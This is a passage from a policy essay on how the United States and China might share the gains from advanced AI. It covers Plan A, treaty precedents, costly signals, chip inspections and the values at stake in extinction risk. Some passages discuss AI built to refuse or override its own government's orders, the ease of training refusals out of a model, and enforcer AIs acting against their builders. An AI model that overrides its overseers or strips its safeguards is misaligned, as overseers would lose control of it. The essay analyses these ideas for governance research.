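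According to a comment in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project's forecasters see about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project builds AI better than top human experts without detection. If the deal began in 2029, the first forecast would imply a failure rate of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a pause would have only a 15 percent chance of lasting 30 years. This supports using the pause quickly, but anyone who signs should also plan for the deal's collapse.

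### Plan A's money and galaxies

In the scenario, governments fund sharing by making computing power scarce. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes an international cap-and-trade system, in which governments limit total computing power and companies trade permits to use it. According to a passage quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the American government collects fees for these permits and for robots, and distributes most of the money to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. In the Webull article, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035.

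Such sums require extraordinary growth. In the scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently. If growth were much slower, the dividend would be much smaller, but the case for a joint limit on AI would not change much.

Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture", since these countries could do little about AI anyway. If the benefits depend on goodwill, the countries have no means of insisting on them later. According to a comment on *Job Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI*, people outside the United States get a smaller dividend, which the scenario includes only because it seemed more plausible.

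Citizens of the two leading powers have a milder form of the same problem, because a government that controls the economy's machines can stop paying them a dividend. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* argues that people have more control if they own capital, either directly or through a public fund, than if they only receive an income. In an extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines and hold a switch to turn them off.

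Even with equal AI, one country's economy could outgrow the other's. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and American output grew by 150 percent a year and Chinese output by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. This goes further than sharing income because it also tries to preserve the military balance that keeps every other promise safe.

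*How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country with a temporary lead could seize resources in the solar system and become permanently stronger than everyone else. Plan A's epilogue and its supplement on space propose distributing claims on distant galaxies, which people could trade. One version releases 10 percent of the resources immediately, another 10 percent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. Another idea is to set aside 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically.

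*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would use their wealth on Earth to buy up the claims, and that whoever was rich when AGI arrived would stay ahead for ever. In Russia in the 1990s, most people sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up controlling the companies. The essay suggests banning the sale of claims. It also argues that a permanent division based on present wealth would encourage people to grab as much as possible beforehand, including by opposing safety rules that delay their profits. A settlement should remove this motive for racing, so the objection applies even for those who do not mind inequality.

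A division of galaxies would also be very hard to police. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, the news could take millions of years to reach the neighbours. Elsewhere, Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. That would avoid making a bad division permanent, but a losing state would be less certain of its share.

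### Would China and the United States sign it?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A describes how each side could punish the other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning on the job, but American regulators think the method is too dangerous. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban. More generally, nations ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

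The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put much of their economy at a rival's mercy without better rules than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replies that public research and exposed computers would be an improvement even if governments had to argue over each case, and he invites better suggestions. He is probably right that this would be better than a secret race. But the critic points to a practical obstacle, because any voting rule that could break a tie would worry whichever government expected to lose the vote.

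China may not think it needs a deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept foreign inspectors. Kokotajlo concedes the point, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes predictions that the United States would insist on staying ahead and that China would never sign a treaty that kept it behind.

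The inspections could also reduce ordinary people's privacy. If nearly all AI runs in monitored data centres, governments could read most of what people ask it. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work if much more of this use were private, but the deal would not force either government to respect that privacy.

### Antarctica, space and the seabed

States have divided or shared resources before anyone could exploit them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the territorial claims of seven countries without recognising or cancelling them. It banned military activity and let the main parties inspect any station. The treaty has held for more than 60 years, mainly because nobody had much to gain by breaking it. Governments came closest to a serious dispute over mining. In 1988 they negotiated rules that would have allowed it, but Australia and France rejected them, and in 1991 the parties agreed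 on a ban instead. They gave up little by doing so, because Antarctic minerals are so expensive to reach.

The Outer Space Treaty bans territorial claims but leaves open who owns extracted materials. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to go further by calling the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and promising to share the benefits. No country that has launched astronauts on its own rockets has ratified it. The states best placed to profit from space accepted limits on what they could claim, but not a duty to share. In 2015, as mining in space began to look possible, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own whatever they extract there.

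The deep seabed is the best test because the parties agreed to share. In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to make large profits by mining lumps of metal on the ocean floor. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made these minerals common heritage and created an international authority to license mining and distribute part of the revenue. The convention also limited production and required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise and to developing countries.

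President Reagan rejected these terms, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, governments dropped its limits on production and its compulsory transfer of technology, and guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat on the authority's council. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States still has not, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

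The revision rescued the agreement by giving the countries with the technology much of what they wanted. This was possible partly because metal prices had fallen and large-scale mining had not begun, so developing countries were giving up revenue that looked distant. With AI, the prize is much larger and the leaders are already known, which is closer to 1946 than to Antarctica. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2018 workshop paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, recommends starting with concrete, lower-stakes issues to build institutions for later. The incident channel that the United States and China have discussed would be one such start. But Antarctica and the early space treaties give little reason to think that cooperation begun when little is at stake will survive once the prize becomes decisive.

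The table compares the main proposals for AI.

| Proposal | Parties | What they share | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies, with payments to the public | Part of very large profits | Sign now, pay once profits pass 0.1% of world output | Suggested rates are too low to slow a race much |
| Knowledge-sharing pact | A leading state and a laggard | Older discoveries, in return for the laggard's restraint | Until the leader makes the decisive breakthrough | The laggard still loses at the end |
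| Joint US–Chinese project | Two rival governments | Control of one project and its results | From development onwards | Either could take the methods to a secret project |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Many member states | The only legal AGI project and its benefits | From development onwards | A major rival may stay out |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then other states | Research, a common ceiling on AI, income and claims in space | From 2029, with superintelligence in 2040 | Disputes have no settled procedure, and the deal may collapse first |

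## What could hold a settlement together once one side is far ahead?

Most of these proposals face the commitment problem, because a future winner would have to keep a promise that it made when it still had something to fear. A settlement can survive only if the leader has arranged beforehand that it cannot cheat or would be worse off if it did, or if the two sides have built something that stops either from getting so far ahead.

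### A promise to leave rivals alone

At a minimum, a leader could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. They call keeping the promise "restraint" and breaking it "trampling". Restraint would let the United States keep its wealth and its lead, so rivals would get much less than a share of the gains. Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a rival that expects to survive has less reason to attack first.

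Rivals would find the promise hard to believe because power and intentions both change. The United States behaves as it does partly because other countries can punish it, so its present conduct is poor evidence of how it would act if they could not. Penalties would also deter it less, since a trillion-dollar fine that would hurt today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made a hundred times larger. Intentions change when elections bring in new leaders, and current leaders may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

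In a simple game in the paper's appendices, the rival first decides whether to attack or wait. If it attacks, it loses *c*. If it waits and the leader later tramples it, it loses a larger amount, *V*. If the rival thinks it will be trampled with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so it waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*.

With *c* = 20 and *V* = 100, the limit is 20 percent. Suppose the rival is sure that the present American government would keep its word, but sees a 5 percent chance each year that leaders who would break it take over for good. The chance that such leaders are in power is 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. The rival would therefore attack if it expected the decisive advantage to arrive in five years, even though it trusts the present government.

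### Which costs would convince a rival?

Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action that is believable because it requires a sacrifice. Patell and Guest consider four kinds. In the examples below, a war reduces the leader's payoff by 20, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

A leader ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its promise. It usually does this by promising in public, which puts its reputation at stake. If an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking the promise, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 better off, so the penalty must be at least 100. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the president.

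Patell and Guest add that a change in the leader's intentions can undermine this solution. Their model does not quite support that, because a penalty of 100 would deter the new leader as well as the old one. A change in intentions matters when the promise depends on the leaders' good character, or when later leaders value domination more than avoiding the penalty.

Sunk costs are costs that the leader pays now, whatever it does later. They can prove good faith only if a restrained leader will pay more than an aggressive one. Here the aggressive leader will pay more, because both avoid a war by paying but only the aggressive one also gains the chance to dominate.

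| Sunk cost | Restrained leader's payoff if it pays | Aggressive leader's payoff if it pays | Payoff of either if it refuses and the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 90 | −20 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | −20 |
| 130 | −130 | −30 | −20 |

When the cost is 10, both kinds of leader pay, so the rival cannot tell which kind it faces. When it is 50, only the aggressive leader pays, and when it is 130, neither does. There is no cost that only a restrained leader would pay.

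Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, have the same defect. The leader pays them later, but it pays them whether it behaves well or badly, so an aggressive leader would promise to pay them and then dominate its rivals anyway.

Reducible costs work more like a deposit, which the leader pays at the start and gets back if it keeps its word. The deposit must again be worth at least 100, but it does not depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise. A restrained leader and an aggressive one would both pay it, so the rival still could not tell them apart. The rival would not need to, because neither leader would gain by breaking its word.

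### Deposits, shields and automatic punishment

An escrow arrangement would put this idea into practice. A third party would hold valuable American property and return it only if the United States kept its promise. If the property had to be returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so the host would never have to return them. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

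The deposit also has to stay large enough. If American output grew 200-fold in a decade, as world output does in Plan A's scenario, a deposit worth 10 percent of output at the start would be worth 0.05 percent by the end. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as historical treasures. Few people would expect the threat of losing such treasures to restrain a government bent on world domination. An aggressive government might also take the deposit back by force, but if the host was ready to destroy it at once, the attacker would have to strike two countries at the same time.

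Active shields, which Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that work only in defence. A shield would stay locked until it detected an enemy attack. To reassure a rival, shields would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and the rival would need to know that nobody could remove the locks. The shields would also have to be impossible to fool, because their owner would want to fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy would want to hide a real one.

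A simpler lock would depend only on location. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile would be useless for a first strike, but it could not retaliate either, so its owner would give up part of its deterrent. Existing locks on American nuclear weapons stop individuals from firing them without authorization, but don't stop the government from using them.

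A leader could also set up a penalty in advance that would take effect automatically if it broke the settlement. Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger a switch that, for example, cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a milder version. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even this automatic penalty therefore depended partly on governments' willingness to apply it.

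A switch would not need anyone's cooperation. But a false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong, and a rival might fake evidence of a first strike to trigger the switch. The leader could also build new weapons or AI systems that lack the switch. Patell and Guest regard all three devices as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

### Could AI refuse to help with conquest?

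The strongest reassurance would be for the leading side to make itself unable to trample the other, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build only AI that lacked the ability to violate another country's sovereignty, or AI that had the ability but would refuse to use it, even if the US government ordered it to.

AI developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want their AI to behave, and these could include respect for sovereignty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states make a similar commitment by using AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If most of an army's planners, programmers and pilots were such agents, a president who ordered an illegal attack would find it hard to carry out.

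Nobody can currently guarantee this behaviour. Users keep finding ways to make AI systems do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply train it to stop refusing. An American government that wanted to dominate its rivals could probably get those weights. A rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed.

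Even an AI that would never design a weapon might discover a material or manufacturing method that made one possible. Banning all research that could lead to such discoveries would give up much of the benefit of advanced AI. The guarantee would also have to cover the AI's successors. A system could refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee, but this would make mistakes in its values very hard to correct. A government could also use the same technique to make much worse principles permanent.

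### How much reassurance is enough?

These objections assume that a rival is almost certain to face a hostile superpower with a decisive advantage. In practice, it may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose it gives these three claims probabilities of 50, 60 and 80 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a 24 percent chance of being conquered, just above the 20 percent threshold from the earlier example, so it attacks.

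If modest measures lowered the last probability from 80 to 50 percent, the overall chance would fall to 15 percent and the rival would wait. If the rival were already sure that the United States would gain the advantage, the same measures would leave the overall chance at 50 percent, and it would attack. Patell and Guest are therefore right that restraint is more useful under uncertainty, but for the same reason, measures that work today could stop working as AI improves.

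Modest measures include regular diplomacy, promotions for officials known for caution, and rules on how the government may use its own AI. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest show how easily such a law could fail to cover an attack by AI. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Publishing new rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons would soon be ready.

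### Devices that bind both sides

When one state makes a promise, its rival has to rely on that state to keep it. Forethought's paper on early agreements instead considers ways for two powers to restrain each other.

Under balanced growth, the two sides would expand together and keep roughly the ratio of power they had agreed on. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. This makes the settlement a repeated game, which works only if both sides care enough about the future and neither can win by cheating once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped maintain such a balance by limiting missile defences, so that neither superpower could attack without fear of a nuclear reply.

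How often each side must check on the other depends on how quickly a cheat could pull ahead. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 150 percent a year while the other grows by 100 percent, the faster one will be twice as big as the other in about three years. If a secret breakthrough let it grow tenfold in a year while the other only doubled, that would take about five months. Forethought also warns that a state might build up the decisive technology in secret, in which case tracking the size of its economy would give others little notice.

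Staged renegotiation would make the first deal smaller. The two powers might divide only the resources they expected to use within 20 years, and promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made it easier to sign. But whichever side is stronger when talks resume can demand better terms. In Forethought's earlier example, a state with a 95 percent chance of winning would insist on at least 63 percent of everything. Both sides would foresee this and might spend the 20 years racing to be the stronger side.

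AI could also enforce a deal against the government that built it. Each power could give an AI system the authority to retaliate for cheating, even if its leaders no longer wanted to. Unlike the Soviet dead hand, such a system could answer a small violation with a small response. Each power could also install a system that would damage its own country if its government broke the deal, and let its rival inspect that system. Inspection would be hard, because the rival must be sure that the system will do what its makers say and that they cannot disable it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar problem with commitments between ordinary AI agents, because a user who disliked what an agent had promised to do could shut it down.

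*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make firm commitments can also encourage extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose one state builds a machine that will start a war unless the state gets 70 percent of the gains. A rival that learns of the machine before building its own will probably give in. But if each builds one before learning of the other's, they get a war that neither wanted. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several parties before they take effect. A machine that needed both states' consent would be safer here because they could not use it to commit to incompatible demands.

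Forethought's most ambitious proposal is a third military force, built by both powers and run by AI systems that must enforce the deal. It might not need to be the strongest of the three. If the two powers have 40 units of force each and the enforcer has 20, the enforcer and whichever power is attacked would have 60 against the attacker's 40. But a power that captured the enforcer would have 60 units itself, so control of the enforcer would decide any war. If one power secretly grew to 70 units, it could defeat the other power and the enforcer combined.

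Forethought suggests that the two powers could design the enforcer's motives together and make them tamper-proof and easy to check. That would remove the main historical objection to a world police force, but it requires solving the same open problem as a guarantee that AI will refuse to help with conquest. Each power would also worry that the other's engineers had hidden a flaw in the design.

The two powers could instead begin to merge by combining functions they now perform separately. European countries did this with trade, competition policy and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. But they did so over decades and mostly under American military protection. With advanced AI, each power might also depend less on anything they shared, because it could quickly build a replacement.

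Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine several devices. It adds that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. An unreliable deal would be better than none if failure merely returned the two powers to the race. But a state that had disarmed or shared its technology might be much worse off after a failure, so the order in which the two sides make concessions matters a great deal.

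### Could AI end the commitment problem?

A bolder claim is that AI could eliminate commitment problems between states. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. States have sometimes created such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. Rival great powers have never done so, because they would have to trust the people in charge. They might trust an AI more if they could confirm that it would follow a fixed set of rules forever.

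AI systems could also help negotiate the deal. Two governments' systems might examine each other's weights, which diplomats cannot do with each other's minds. They might then train a new system together and keep it in joint custody. Imperfect checks might be enough, because a government that expected its rival to become overwhelmingly stronger within months might accept a small risk of being cheated. Its leaders might also find it easier to hand over control if AI was already running much of their armed forces.

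On this view, even small agreements would tend to grow into a permanent one, because each state would rather give up its weapons for good, on acceptable terms, than leave the balance of power open to challenge. One enforcer would eventually hold all military power, and a later section discusses the moral questions this raises. The terms would favour whoever was strong when they were agreed. If the AI systems served leaders personally rather than their countries, a few leaders could divide the world among themselves.

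The main objection is that, as the stakes rise, a government that fears losing may go to war before AI can enforce a deal. Suppose that AI enforcement becomes possible at a rate of 10 percent a year, while war or one side's victory ends the chance of a deal at a rate of 5 percent a year. Enforcement then arrives first with probability 10/(10 + 5), or 67 percent. If faster AI progress doubled both rates, the probability would still be 67 percent. If it doubled the rate for enforcement but tripled the rate for war or victory, the probability would fall to 57 percent. So even if better AI makes deals easier, it lowers the chance that enforcement arrives in time unless it speeds up enforcement by at least as large a factor as it increases the danger.

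An enforcer that both sides trust may not be ready in time. A state can use a new weapon as soon as it works, but an enforcer is useless until two hostile governments trust it. The best time to agree on shares is before anyone knows who will win, which is probably long before such an enforcer exists. Early agreements would therefore have to rely on cruder methods, mainly inspections of the computers that advanced AI needs.

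### What can inspectors check now?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives inspectors three tasks. They must make sure that nobody misuses the AI chips they already monitor, that every new chip goes to a monitored site, and that nobody has hidden a dangerous number of existing chips.

Inspectors could check monitored chips by watching the machines, measuring their power and network use, and repeating some of the declared work to see if the results match. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their circuits.

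Hidden chips are a harder problem. The table shows how quickly a secret site could carry out 10²⁴ calculations, the limit for training an AI in a draft treaty described below. It measures the site's computing power in Nvidia H100 chips and assumes they run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Size of site, in H100s | Power needed | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
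|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, unusual for a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | None, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites were not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state were actively hiding its chips. In a year, a site with 10,000 could do about 300 times as much computing as the treaty would allow for training one model.

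Records help limit how many AI chips a state could hide. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of chips. That would leave about 300,000 of today's chips unaccounted for, enough for 30 sites with 10,000 chips each.

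Some of the tools for verifying a settlement already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, although it takes many inspectors and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposed audit, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera. The United States could use these tours to enforce its export controls and apply what it learns to a later treaty.

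Inspectors also need to check what chips are doing without learning a company's or an army's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which equipment at the edge of a data centre records a short, timestamped code for all the data that goes in or out. Inspectors can later ask the owner to prove that its declared work matches those codes. If it does not, the owner may have used the computers for something else.

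### What would MIRI's draft treaty check?

The most complete plan for such inspections is a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute that criticised deterrence by sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty could keep any state from getting far ahead while governments negotiated how to divide future gains, which the treaty itself does not settle.

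| What the treaty covers | Rule | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new AI | Ban above 10²⁴ calculations, and advance approval above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors review code and data on site |
| Existing chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s move to declared sites within 120 days | Registers, sales records, intelligence and inspections |
| New chips | Authorities track each chip from factory to declared site | Monitoring of chip and memory factories |
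| Use of chips | No prohibited training | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeated work |
| Research | Ban on work that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Interviews, job records and whistleblowers |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit of that size would affect few private individuals. A cluster at the limit would need about two years to reach the amount of compute at which the treaty bans training. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters near the limit would be hard to find, and they hope that whistleblowers would reveal some of them. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

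The ban on research is the most controversial part, but without it the other limits would soon become obsolete. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years, which would nearly fit in one container. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of the most important researchers. But a few people working on a very different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

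The draft has a serious gap in its rules for surprise inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it. The draft also lets each power run its own intelligence operations, but these carry no right to enter a suspected site.

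Before leaving the treaty, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries, much as in Patell and Guest's escrow. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes. Members would agree in advance not to treat such measures as aggression, which might keep a limited strike from starting a wider war.

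Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will was missing. They also assumed that existing AI could not do much to advance AI research by itself. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do as well as look for new ones. MIRI considers monitoring existing models much harder than detecting a large training run.

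The same difficulty would be more extreme in a settlement that allowed superintelligence. Inspectors might know exactly how many chips a superintelligence was using and still not know whether its work on sensors would improve medical scanners or reveal a rival's submarines. Rivals therefore have a better chance of enforcing an agreement that begins while they can still rely on counting chips. They could then use the delay to test the shields, deposits and joint enforcers that a later stage would need.

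## What do the calculations assume about what matters?

A government could trust every inspector and still refuse to sign a settlement because it does not think the outcomes the settlement would prevent are bad enough to justify signing. The payoffs in the earlier sections' models represent such judgements. Setting them requires deciding how much freedom, survival and national pride are worth, and people who agree on all the facts can still value these differently.

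### How bad would a rival's victory be?

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at *v* and a catastrophe at 0. If it races, a catastrophe happens with probability *r*, and otherwise each side wins half the time. If it holds back, the rival wins safely. Racing is worth (1 − *r*)(0.5 + 0.5*v*) and holding back is worth *v*, so racing is better if

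*r* < 1 − *v*/(0.5 + 0.5*v*).

| Value of a rival's safe victory (*v*) | Racing is better if the risk of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0 | 100% |

Suppose two advisers both put the risk at 20 percent. One sees the rival as a slightly worse version of their own country (*v* = 0.9) and recommends holding back. The other sees it as a tyranny (*v* = 0.2) and recommends racing. More research on AI would not settle their disagreement, which is about how bad it would be for the rival to win ("enmity" in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model). An adviser who thought life under the rival would be worse than extinction would race at any risk.

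People have defended both ends of the table. "Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the opposite view from Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project at a risk of about three in a million. In the example, that limit implies a *v* of 0.999994.

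The example assumes that the rival would win safely if left alone. If the rival's project had a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the limit would rise from 5 to 15 percent for the first adviser, but only from 67 to 70 percent for the second. The risk from a rival's project therefore matters most to people who would not much mind the rival winning.

### Do only people now alive count?

How bad a catastrophe is depends on whom it harms. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count, while on an impersonal view, extinction is also bad because it prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Many people find it odd to say that someone who never exists has lost anything. But if future people do not count at all, it would not matter if everyone now alive happily agreed to have no children and let humanity end.

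*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out what follows from the person-affecting view. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

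That figure depends heavily on the length of the new lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people valued each future year 3 percent less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the limit would be only 44 percent even with the 1,400-year lifespan.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. About 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes during each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). This formula assumes that people value all years equally.

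| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |

The best time to launch changes greatly if what matters is the death of humanity rather than of individuals, as the impersonal view holds. *m*₀ then becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent and a successful launch would remove it. If safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 1 percent instead of 19 percent. Starting from 20 percent, humanity should wait 29 years instead of eight months.

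Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves that view aside, and its preface on the forum LessWrong advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. A critic on the forum objected that living people also care about their children and about the world not ending. The reply was that a narrow view is worth studying because it may be one part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

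Bostrom's conclusion supports a race less than readers might infer from the 97 percent figure. Researchers can probably learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test, so in the paper Bostrom often recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. A state or company in a close race could not risk that pause.

The economist Charles Jones (2023) gets much lower limits on acceptable extinction risk by considering income as well as length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he asks what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At γ = 1, people value income by its logarithm, as the states in Forethought's example valued resources. At γ = 2 or more, there is a ceiling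 on how good money can make a life. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times what an average American consumes in a year.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income justifies a risk of only 7 percent, because people who already live well have little to gain from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because their benefit is not limited in this way.

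In Jones's model, concern for the future can make society less cautious if AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite income, giving much more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent. In that case, births stay the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and a society that refuses AI gives up all those extra years of life.

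This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could get the same medicine 30 years later at a much lower risk, concern for the future would be a reason to wait. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. He also points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than the table allows.

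### Whose payoff is it?

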